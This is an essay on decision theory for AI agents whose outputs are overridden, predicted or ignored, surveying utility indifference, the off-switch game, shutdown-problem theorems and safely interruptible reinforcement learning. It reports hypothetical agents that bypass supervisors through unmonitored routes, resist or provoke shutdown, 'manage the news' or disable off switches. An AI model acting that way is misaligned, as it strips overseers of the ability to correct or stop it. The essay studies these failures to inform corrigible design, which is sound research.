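# How AI agents should reason about their own outputs when told these are overridden, predicted or ignored

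## Outputs, executed actions and the main theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with certain beliefs and goals should choose among its options. Textbook problems usually assume that whatever the agent chooses happens. With an AI system this is often untrue. A language model that handles a company's purchasing produces only text. Other software reads the text and places the order, and a person or a second program can intervene before that happens. The company can also run the same model on the same request in advance, or ask it for an answer that nobody needs. Sometimes the model learns about such an arrangement from its instructions or infers it from the setting, which raises the question of whether it should then choose differently.

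Part of the difficulty is that the usual picture of an agent separates it too cleanly from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined channel through which her choices affect it, and she may share it with copies of herself or with others who can predict what she will do. A deployed AI system is often in Emmy's situation, even though its text inputs and outputs make it look like Alexei on a diagram.

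### Output, executed action and policy

An AI system's "choice" can mean its output, the executed action or its policy. The output is what the system produces in response to an input, before anyone changes or uses it. The executed action is what then happens, which may differ from the output. The policy is the rule that sets an output, or a probability for each output, for every possible input, including inputs the system never receives. If a purchasing model writes "supplier A" and the company buys from supplier C, the output is "supplier A" and the executed action is the purchase from C. The policy is the rule that produced "supplier A" for this request and might have produced "supplier B" for another.

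Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built this separation into the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The standard model has a policy π that gives each action a probability in each state. They add a function, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent has policy π. The standard model is the special case in which this probability equals the one the policy gives. They call π the virtual policy, and the probabilities of the actions that actually take place the empirical policy.

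The extra function can represent a filter that removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, a damaged motor, or the errors introduced when engineers compress a network to fit smaller hardware. It can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects the network's internal activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. Such a supervisor could treat the same output from two agents differently.

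*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal diagram in which the agent's decision affects the next state only through a separate variable, the potentially overridden decision. The agent may know the rule for overrides, but it cannot make its decision depend on the outcome of the override, which is determined after it decides.

An agent may be told that its output will or may be overridden, that it has been predicted, or that it is ignored. An output is overridden if another action replaces it before it takes effect. It is predicted if a predictor, which can be a person or a program, has forecast it and acted on the forecast. It is ignored if nobody carries it out and nobody whose behaviour matters to the outcome reads it. For example, if a developer reads unused answers when deciding whether to retrain the system, those answers are not ignored.

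A message changes what the agent believes, and the belief can be wrong. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists rarely keep beliefs and facts formally apart, and he adds a separate variable to his own model for the agent's beliefs about the world. In the cases below, the messages are true and the agent believes them.

### A purchasing assistant

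A purchasing assistant receives a request for printer paper and outputs one of two suppliers, A or B. An order from A is worth 10 to the company and an order from B is worth 6. The assistant's only goal is to maximize the value of the order. With no further information, it should output A.

In the supervisor case, a supervisor may substitute supplier C, whose order is worth 4. How often this happens can vary, and it may depend on the assistant's output.

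In the copy case, the company ran an exact copy of the assistant on the same request the night before and placed the order the copy named. The order had already gone out by the time the assistant produced its own output.

In the filing case, the assistant's answer goes into a file that nobody opens, and a buyer picks the supplier on other grounds.

In every case, the values 10, 6 and 4 belong to the executed order, not to the output. Today's output has no influence on the order in either the copy case or the filing case. In the copy case, however, the output and the order share an origin, because the same program answered the same request twice. The main theories of choice disagree about whether an agent should consider this shared origin when deliberating.

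### Expected value, conditioning and intervention

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the supervisor substitutes C a quarter of the time, whatever the assistant outputs. Output A then has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, and output B has 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5.

These probabilities must be the probabilities of outcomes if the agent takes the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to hold the probability of passing fixed when studying would raise it. So the probabilities must vary with the option. They can do so in two ways, and the word "if" does not settle which is right.

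Conditioning on an option treats it as evidence. The probability of a state S given an act A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A, so it is defined only when A has a probability above zero. An event can be evidence of its causes as well as its effects. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too. One toss doesn't affect the other, but the first result is evidence of the bias, which affects both.

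Intervention, written do(a), sets a variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it with a gas grill. The gas knob and the igniter normally determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Suppose the knob is at high, but someone produces a low flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. To model this, one replaces the equation that tied the flame to the gas and the igniter with "flame = low" and leaves every other equation alone. The meat comes out rare, and the knob stays at high. A cook who merely saw the low flame might infer that somebody had turned the knob down, but a cook who produced it this way learns nothing about the knob's position.

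Intervention in this sense is an operation on a model, whereas an override is an event in the world. An override corresponds to an intervention on the executed action if the supervisor orders from C regardless of the output, but not if the supervisor substitutes C only when the output is A, because the output then still helps to determine the order.

The diagram for the copy case needs four variables. Arrows run from "program and request" to "last night's answer" and to "today's output", and another runs from "last night's answer" to "order". No arrow leaves "today's output". The diagram has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, with the program in the place of the lesion. In that problem, which Sjölander uses as his running example, a genetic lesion makes people prone to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer, so smoking and cancer are correlated even if smoking is harmless.

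*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives close to the smallest numerical example of this structure. A common cause U equals 1 with probability p, and the variables X and Y both take the value of U. Observing X = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from p to 1, but the intervention do(X = 1) leaves it at p, because setting X gives no information about U.

The same arithmetic applies to the assistant. Suppose its program is deterministic and, before it finishes deliberating, it assigns probability 0.7 to being a program that answers A to this request. (Whether an agent can coherently hold such a probability about itself is a separate problem.) If it conditions on output A, it is certain that last night's answer was also A, so the order is worth 10. If it conditions on output B, the order is worth 6. Under intervention, the two outputs tie, because the order is worth 0.7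 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 under both do(A) and do(B).

### Three theories of choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, so the agent calculates with do(a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the motive by distinguishing efficacy from auspiciousness: a good decision should bring about a good outcome, and a mere sign of one has no value in itself. In the copy case, CDT is indifferent between the two outputs.

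Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, conditional on performing it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes this as choosing the act that would be the best news to hear one had taken. In the copy case, output A is better news than output B, by 10 to 6.

In policy-based decision theory, the agent chooses the policy, or the result of its decision procedure, that does best overall, counting its effects everywhere that policy or procedure operates. In the copy case, the procedure ran twice. If it returns A now, it also returned A last night, so the assistant outputs A.

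The policy-based approach has two main versions. One is updateless decision theory, which goes back to Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S, which receives an input X and must return an output Y. He proposes considering what would follow if S returned Y on X, in every program that runs S or something logically equivalent to S. The company's purchasing system last night was such a program. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out a form in which the algorithm first scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs without looking at its actual input, then looks up that input in the best mapping. If the assistant can receive four inputs (the bare request, or the request with one of the three messages) and can name either of two suppliers, it has sixteen deterministic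 mappings to score.

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, evaluates choices by intervention, as CDT does. But where a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the mathematical function it computes, and lets the change spread to everything that depends on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. If we imagine one giving a different sum, we should imagine the other changing too. FDT and EDT both favour A in the copy case, but they disagree about the smoking lesion. A lesion computes nothing, so changing the function's output does not change whether the agent has the lesion, and an FDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. An agent who follows standard EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

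Both versions have unsolved problems. Functional decision theory needs a map of what depends on a function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive such a map from observation, though this can often be done for ordinary causes. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might meet, which no realistic agent can do.

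The three theories often give the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares show from their equations that this happens when the act causes everything correlated with it, apart from the agent's own decision procedure. The assistant with no message meets this condition, as does the assistant whose supervisor substitutes C at random. The condition typically fails when there is a predictor.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle about a predicted choice. Sjölander partly blames authors who claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and the complaint seems fair. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares as driven by the intuition that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. Causal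 decision theorists answer that some situations reward irrationality, so an agent who comes out richer may still have chosen badly.

### How a language model produces an output

These theories treat an output as a single event, but a language model builds its output one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the network calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given all the text so far. A separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one token according to those probabilities. That token is added to the end of the text, and the process repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it.

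Suppose the assistant has written "Order from supplier" and the network gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" a probability of 0.2. Sampling from these probabilities produces B in about one run in five. If engineers set the sampler to always take the most probable token, every run produces A. The policy therefore depends on both the network and the sampler settings, and the machine does not store it as a list of inputs and outputs. Random sampling also raises a question about what counts as a choice, one that human deliberation does not raise in the same form.

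Once the sampler has picked B, every later token depends on a text that contains B, and the assistant may well give reasons for preferring that supplier. The model would compute those tokens the same way if a person had typed the B. This matters because the system's operator has full control of the text. The operator can delete a finished answer before any other program reads it, or change "A" to "C" on its way to the ordering software. The operator can also write the opening of the answer, which is called prefill, and let the model continue.

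Re-running the model is just as easy, so the copy case is an ordinary event. But if both runs draw at random from probabilities that the assistant knows to be 0.8 and 0.2, an output of B today is no evidence that last night's copy also wrote B, just as heads from a coin of known bias is no evidence about the next toss. Today's output is strong evidence about the copy's output when the sampler always takes the most probable token, or when the assistant does not know its own probabilities and its output helps to reveal them.

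## When an override should change the choice and when it should not

Suppose the supervisor substitutes supplier C with probability q, and q stays the same whatever the assistant outputs and whatever the suppliers' goods turn out to be worth. The expected values are then:

A: (1 − q) × 10 + q × 4

B: (1 − q) × 6 + q × 4

The terms for the substituted order cancel, so A beats B by (1 − q) × 4. The gap is 3 when q is 0.25 and 0.04 when q is 0.99, and it stays above zero for every q below 1. An assistant that expects an override of this kind should therefore output A, as it would without one.

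The result holds for any number of suppliers and any value of C. An independent override multiplies the value of every output by the same positive number and then adds the same constant, which cannot change their order. The supervisor may pick the substitute at random, as long as the substitute's expected value doesn't vary with the output.

Under CDT, an override is independent of the output if the output has no influence on it. Under EDT, the output must also carry no evidence about the override. Suppose a supervisor ran a copy of the assistant last night, saw it answer A and decided to block today's order. That override is independent under CDT but not under EDT, because the assistant's answer today is evidence of what the copy answered.

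An independent override reduces what is at stake, which can justify deliberating less but gives the assistant no reason to prefer B. Suppose that comparing the suppliers costs the company 1, and that without a comparison the assistant would pick between A and B at random, for an average of 8. If q is the probability of an override, the comparison gains 2 × (1 − q) on average, so it is worth its cost only if q is below one half.

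*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the same effect from the designer's side and calls it effective disbelief. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that is unsure about the coin will do the same if its reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward. In general, if an agent gets a fixed reward when some event happens, and it cannot affect the event's probability, it acts as if the event could never happen. For the purchasing assistant, the event is the override and the fixed reward is 4.

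### When the override is certain

At q = 1 both outputs lead to an order worth 4, so the effects of execution no longer give a reason to prefer either one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's equivalence also fails here. To calculate what an agent would do if it believed no override would happen, they divide by the probability of no override, which is now zero.

The assistant may still have other reasons to prefer one output. The supervisor may read its answer before discarding it and use it to choose next month's default supplier. Developers may train the next version of the assistant on its logged answers, including overridden ones. These are causal effects, so all three theories count them. (What a trained agent learns from overrides is a separate matter that depends on the training method.) The output can also be evidence of what copies of the assistant do. If the company runs copies in offices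 without a supervisor, and their answers tend to match this one, EDT and policy-based theories favour A but CDT does not, as in the copy case.

There is a good case for an assistant to answer as if its output counted, even when it is certain the output will be overridden. Doing so does no harm if the output cannot be executed, and it gives the right answer if there is some chance that the override will fail. It also leaves an accurate record of what the assistant would have chosen.

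But at q = 1 the advice only breaks a tie. It does not follow from the value of the order, and a reader's purposes can outweigh it. For example, if a tester has disconnected the ordering software and asks for a badly formed order to check whether a filter catches it, the assistant should write one, though it should never do so if the software were running. The advice also becomes ambiguous when overrides are selective.

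### Selective overrides

Suppose an order from supplier A is worth 10, one from B is worth 6, and one from C is worth 4. The supervisor never changes B, but changes A to C with probability r. Choosing A is then worth 10 − 6r on average, so the assistant should choose A if r is below 2/3. If r is above 2/3, it should choose B, even though A is the better supplier, because an attempt to order from A will probably end in an order from C.

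The threshold depends on the value of the supervisor's replacement. If the replacement were worth 7 instead of 4, A would be better at every r, because even a blocked attempt to order from A would be worth more than an order from B. If it were worth 12, the assistant would gain from being overruled and would have a reason to provoke an override.

An override can also depend on the facts that determine the payoffs. Suppose half of A's deliveries are defective, so that an order from A is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. With no supervisor, A has an expected value of 0 and B of 6, so the assistant should output B. Now add a supervisor who inspects A's stock each morning and, if he finds a defect, places the day's order with C whatever the assistant outputs. Outputting A is then worth 10 on days without a defect and 4 on days with one, an average of 7. Outputting B is worth 6 and 4 on those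 days, an average of 5. The assistant should now output A, even though the probability of an override is one half for either output.

This reliance on the supervisor is reasonable only while he is there and does his job. If he leaves and the assistant keeps naming A, the expected value of its orders drops to 0, whereas naming B would give 6. Suppose the assistant thinks he is still inspecting with probability s. Then A is worth 7s and B is worth 6 − s, so A is better only if s is above 3/4. The same threshold applies if the supervisor is certainly present but catches a fraction s of the defects. An assistant that learned to name A under a careful inspector would therefore be wrong to keep doing so under one who misses a third of the defects.

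A voter in a large election faces a similar calculation. Her vote will almost certainly not decide the result, and when it doesn't, the same candidate wins whatever she does. She can therefore choose between the candidates by assuming that her vote decides, for the same reason that the assistant can disregard an independent override. (The small probability does matter to whether voting is worth the trip.)

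She can learn something from the assumption, however, if other voters know things that she doesn't. For example, a juror might lean towards acquittal on a jury that can convict only unanimously. Her vote decides the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If each of them has noticed something different in the evidence, their agreement is a strong sign of guilt, which she should consider before voting.

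The assistant with the morning inspector is in the juror's position, because its output takes effect only on days when the inspector has found no defect, and on those days A is worth 10. "Answer as if the output counted" can mean "imagine there is no supervisor", which leads to B, or "assume the output will take effect", which leads to A. Here A is correct. But if the supervisor blocks only A, and does so more than two-thirds of the time, assuming that the output will take effect still leads to A, which is then the wrong choice. The calculation that works in every case is to multiply the probability that the output takes effect by the value of the order when it does, then add the probability of an override multiplied by the value of the substitute when an override happens.

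### Utility indifference

Now suppose the assistant could avoid an override by sending its order to A through a route the supervisor doesn't monitor. With an independent override, this would raise the expected value of the order from 10 − 6q to 10. So an override that gives the assistant no reason to change suppliers still gives it a reason to bypass the supervisor. Researchers have proposed several designs to remove that reason.

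In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives its makers do not fully understand, with a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would plan to take control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful defection. Armstrong gets this result without knowing the AI's goals in detail, by correcting its utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. He groups all the possible worlds that share a history up to some chance event. From the utility of each world where the event happens, he subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds where it doesn't. The two averages are then equal, so the AI gains nothing by changing the event's probability.

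In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues apply the method to a shutdown button. Their agent takes an action a₁, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then takes another action. It has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and one for shutdown, U_S. If it simply switches from U_N to U_S when the button is pressed, it may pay to prevent the press when U_S offers too little, or pay to cause it when U_S offers too much. They therefore add a correction to U_S:

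f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The two possibilities then have the same expected value after every first action. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it believed that nobody would press the button. Once it observes a press, it shuts down as U_S requires.

For the purchasing assistant, the correction is 6 when the supervisor replaces A and 2 when he replaces B. Output A then counts as 10 and output B as 6 however often he intervenes, as long as an override is not certain. The assistant therefore gains nothing by evading him. The 2/3 threshold also no longer applies, so the assistant will name A even if he nearly always blocks it. In effect, the designer has built in the advice to answer as if the output will take effect.

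One of the two objections that Soares and colleagues raise to their own design concerns the machines an agent builds. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy construction equipment and could make the equipment stop safely when the shutdown button is pressed. It will not accept any loss in U_N to do so, even if runaway equipment would be a disaster under U_S, because the correction compensates it in advance for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

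The other objection is that the agent will "manage the news". In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the shutdown button stays unpressed unless the agent intervenes. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value conditional on no press is 10, and the correction credits the agent with the same 10 if the arm presses the button. The agent therefore expects 10 either way and builds the arm, so the design gives it a reason to cause a shutdown when it was supposed to remove any such reason.

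The purchasing assistant would make the same error. Suppose the supervisor replaces A only when it is defective, and the replacement is worth 0. Output A is then worth 5, less than B's 6, but the corrected assistant scores A at 10.

Soares and colleagues compare this with the old complaint that EDT recommends managing the news, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke develop a version of that idea. In their example, a robot at a concert hall is meant to give wristbands only to adults, and it later earns a reward for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. It therefore learns to give everyone a wristband. They fix this by basing the drinks reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot cannot influence that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes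 to be adults.

This works where a suitable default policy exists, but Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that it doesn't help when people want their decisions to control the robot in the actual world, as they do with a shutdown button. For that purpose they offer a second method, in which the drinks reward applies only to the one customer in a hundred whose identification a person has checked independently. Neither method resolves the objection about construction equipment, which Soares and colleagues considered the harder of the two objections to fix.

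Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a further weakness in a simpler form of indifference, where the agent receives its compensation only once it has reached a state in which people can shut it down. The agent avoids that state if it can gain a little by reusing the shutdown button's parts, though not if avoiding it would leave the agent slightly worse off.

### The off-switch game

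When a supervisor presses the button, a sensible assistant might wonder why, whereas an indifferent agent treats the press as just something that happens to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an act but does not know its value to her, U. It can act at once (which yields U), switch itself off (which yields 0), or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

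A rational person allows the act only if U is at least zero. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so it is never worse in expectation than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Suppose the purchasing assistant can order from A, whose goods are worth 10 or −10 with equal chance, or order nothing. Both choices have an expected value of 0. Asking a buyer who knows the state of the goods has an expected value of 5.

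Waiting has no advantage if the person's decision is independent of U. If she allows the act with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p times the expected value of U, which cannot exceed the value of the better option between acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press of the off switch to a lightning strike. This is another independent override, so it does not change the ranking of acts and gives the robot no reason to welcome it.

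Real supervisors fall somewhere between perfect judgment and lightning. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the act as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her reversals track value, and the second is what it would lose if they were random. A robot should not defer if it is nearly certain of its judgment and its supervisor's decisions hardly track value. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

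Later work has extended the result to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

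Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that under realistic assumptions there is no guarantee that an AI agent will defer to humans. In his main example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is perfectly reliable, she approves with probability 0.9 and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking her first has an expected value of 40.5.

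Her answer might misrepresent her preference, because the line is noisy or because she is deceiving Rob or herself. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. The more confident Rob is to begin with, the smaller the error rate that makes him stop asking.

An agent that defers gets free information, which is supposed to be worth having, but Neth explains that it also gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would still expect a small gain from booking after Alice said no, so her answer is useless to him and committing to obey it lowers his expected gain.

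Neth also doubts that every agent would value the information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditioning. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it, and so can an agent that doubts it will update correctly. No realistic machine can be sure that it will update exactly, because the computation is too hard.

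One could reply that Rob should not defer to an unreliable signal, just as the car should not defer to the toddler. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given what he believes. But the game was appealing because designers who could not specify human preferences correctly would still get a machine that let them correct it. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. One could also reply that failures would be rare, but Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible and that people misreport their preferences all the time.

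Carey had already constructed such a case, in which a programming error gives the agent the wrong reward function one time in ten. The faulty agent ignores the order to shut down because it is confident that the order is mistaken. Hard-coding the agent to obey makes the expected result positive again, until the agent finds a way to avoid the states where it can receive the order.

Neth's arithmetic is hard to dispute, and the formula for Δ already implied that a confident robot with a fallible supervisor may refuse to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The game explains when an agent that shares its supervisor's aims would welcome an override, but it does not safeguard against an agent that is wrong about those aims and sure of itself.

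### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The remaining design is meant for shutdown, an override that replaces all of an agent's later actions with inactivity, and it does not rely on the agent's beliefs about what people want. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that explain why such an override is difficult to build in. Roughly, an agent that has a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence a later press.

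Indifference does not avoid the problem. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley contrasts this with a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can survive such improvements. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

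His own solution, set out in later work, is to train agents with very large gaps. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an agent's working life, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length. It should have no preference between any two of different lengths, however good or bad they are, which here means that it chooses between them at random.

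In practice, an agent's options give each length some probability, so he adds conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy. Together they imply that the agent ranks its options by adding up the expected utility of each option given each possible length, without weighting by how probable each length is. The agent behaves like someone who is certain that she can't change her chance of dying at any given moment, and who may therefore still save for old age but won't pay for protection.

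An agent that wants only paperclips illustrates the result. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip when shutdown comes early and 3 when it comes late, and early shutdown has a probability of 0.9. If it resists, it uses resources that could have made one paperclip, so it makes 0 or 2, but the probability of early shutdown falls to 0.1. An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The agent with gaps compares 1 with 0 for early shutdown and 3 with 2 for late shutdown, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is useless to its owners and it has no doubts about that goal. The argument works only if allowing shutdown is better for the agent at one or more possible lengths and no worse at any. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance uses up resources.

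Indifference to shutdown can make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can work and make $1, or steal and make $2. Theft leads to early shutdown with probability 0.99, and honest work with probability 0.01. If the agent survives, it makes another $100 either way. The expected total is $100 for work and $3 for theft, but the agent steals because theft pays more both if it is shut down early ($2 against $1) and if it survives ($102 against $101). Like the indifferent purchasing assistant that names A when the supervisor nearly always blocks it, this agent ignores an effect of its choice that its user would care about.

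Thornley replies that such an agent still lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to count theft as a loss and repeat the process until its choices are acceptable. He concedes that these agents can also manage the news, for example by building a second machine in advance that will resist shutdown only if a coin lands heads. He expects the resources this takes to deter them in most cases, and expects any agents that still do it to act openly and use few resources. Thornley and his coauthors report that the training method works on simple reinforcement learning agents. Retraining is a good response to a theft of $2, but it would come too late if the agent's first reckless choice did irreversible damage.

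## What reinforcement learning agents learn when their actions are overridden

A reinforcement learning agent usually isn't told when its actions are overridden. A supervisor replaces some of its actions during training, and the agent adjusts for this only through the rewards that follow. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep these overrides from distorting what the agent learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days.

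If the shutdowns count as part of the task, the robot is right to adapt to them. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a second policy that temporarily takes control of the robot's actions, as if the robot had decided to stop. Roughly, they call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, doesn't have it, but a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

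### States, rewards and action values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to the next state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

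Many algorithms estimate action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. An agent with accurate values for the best policy can pick the action with the highest value in each state. The agent learns these values by trial and error. After each step, it calculates a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times an estimate of the next state's value. It then moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards the target. This fraction is the learning rate.

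Langlois and Everitt extend the standard model with a function, P_A, for the executed action, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. At each step the agent supplies a policy, and the environment returns the executed action, a reward and a new state. The agent then updates the value of the executed action, even if its own policy would have chosen something else. This leaves open how to estimate the value of the next state when someone may override the agent there too.

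### Four learning objectives

Langlois and Everitt analyze four objectives. In the standard model they all lead to an optimal policy, but overrides separate them.

| Objective | Algorithm | Target for Q(s, a) | Overrides it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | None: compares the total rewards of whole policies | Present and future |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) in the next state s′ | None |
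| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy | None |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action executed in s′ | Future only |

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move towards those that earned more reward. They use only each policy's total reward, so what they learn reflects anything that affects that total, including a supervisor. The other three algorithms use the structure of the task to learn faster, but this can leave the supervisor's effect out of what they learn.

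One update for the warehouse robot shows where the difference arises. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and a shift ends after one sorting job or one trip. The robot currently estimates the value of going outside at 0.8. For its next action once outside, it estimates the value of carrying a box at 1 and of stopping at 0. The robot goes outside, receives a reward of 0, and rain starts to fall. Its policy is to carry a box, but the operator makes it stop.

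Q-learning uses the highest value available outside, so its target for going out is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the estimate rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the robot's own policy, which is to carry, so it makes the same update. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

Over many shifts, half of them wet, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa settle on a value of 0.9 for going out, while empirical Sarsa settles on an average of 0.45. Staying in to sort is worth 0.6, so a robot trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa keeps going out, and one trained with empirical Sarsa stays in.

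All three algorithms assign the reward of 0 to "stop", the action the robot actually took, so none of them lowers the value of carrying a box. This is why empirical Sarsa allows for overrides in later states but not in the current one. This matters for the purchasing assistant, whose task has only one step. If the supervisor replaces A with C nine times out of ten and never replaces B, naming A yields 4.6 on average and naming B yields 6. All three algorithms still learn that an order from A is worth 10, so they name A. Only an agent that maximizes reward would name B, which is the better answer by the calculation for selective overrides.

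Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways of avoiding overrides. An agent can steer towards states where overrides constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also choose actions, or shape its whole policy, so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene. Reward maximization encourages both. Empirical Sarsa encourages only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa encourage neither.

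### Conditions on the result

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the task without overrides. This extends the 2016 result for Q-learning to overrides that depend on the agent's entire policy. The proof requires every action to be taken infinitely often in every state, so the guarantee does not hold if a supervisor always blocks an action. Orseau and Armstrong needed a similar condition. They let the probability of an interruption approach 1 during training, but only slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

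In some tasks, empirical Sarsa has no policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a task with three actions, in which a supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Action 1 is worth 2. Action 3 is worth more than 2 if the policy chooses it with probability less than 1, but only −0.8 if the policy chooses it with certainty. The agent therefore always has a reason to change its policy.

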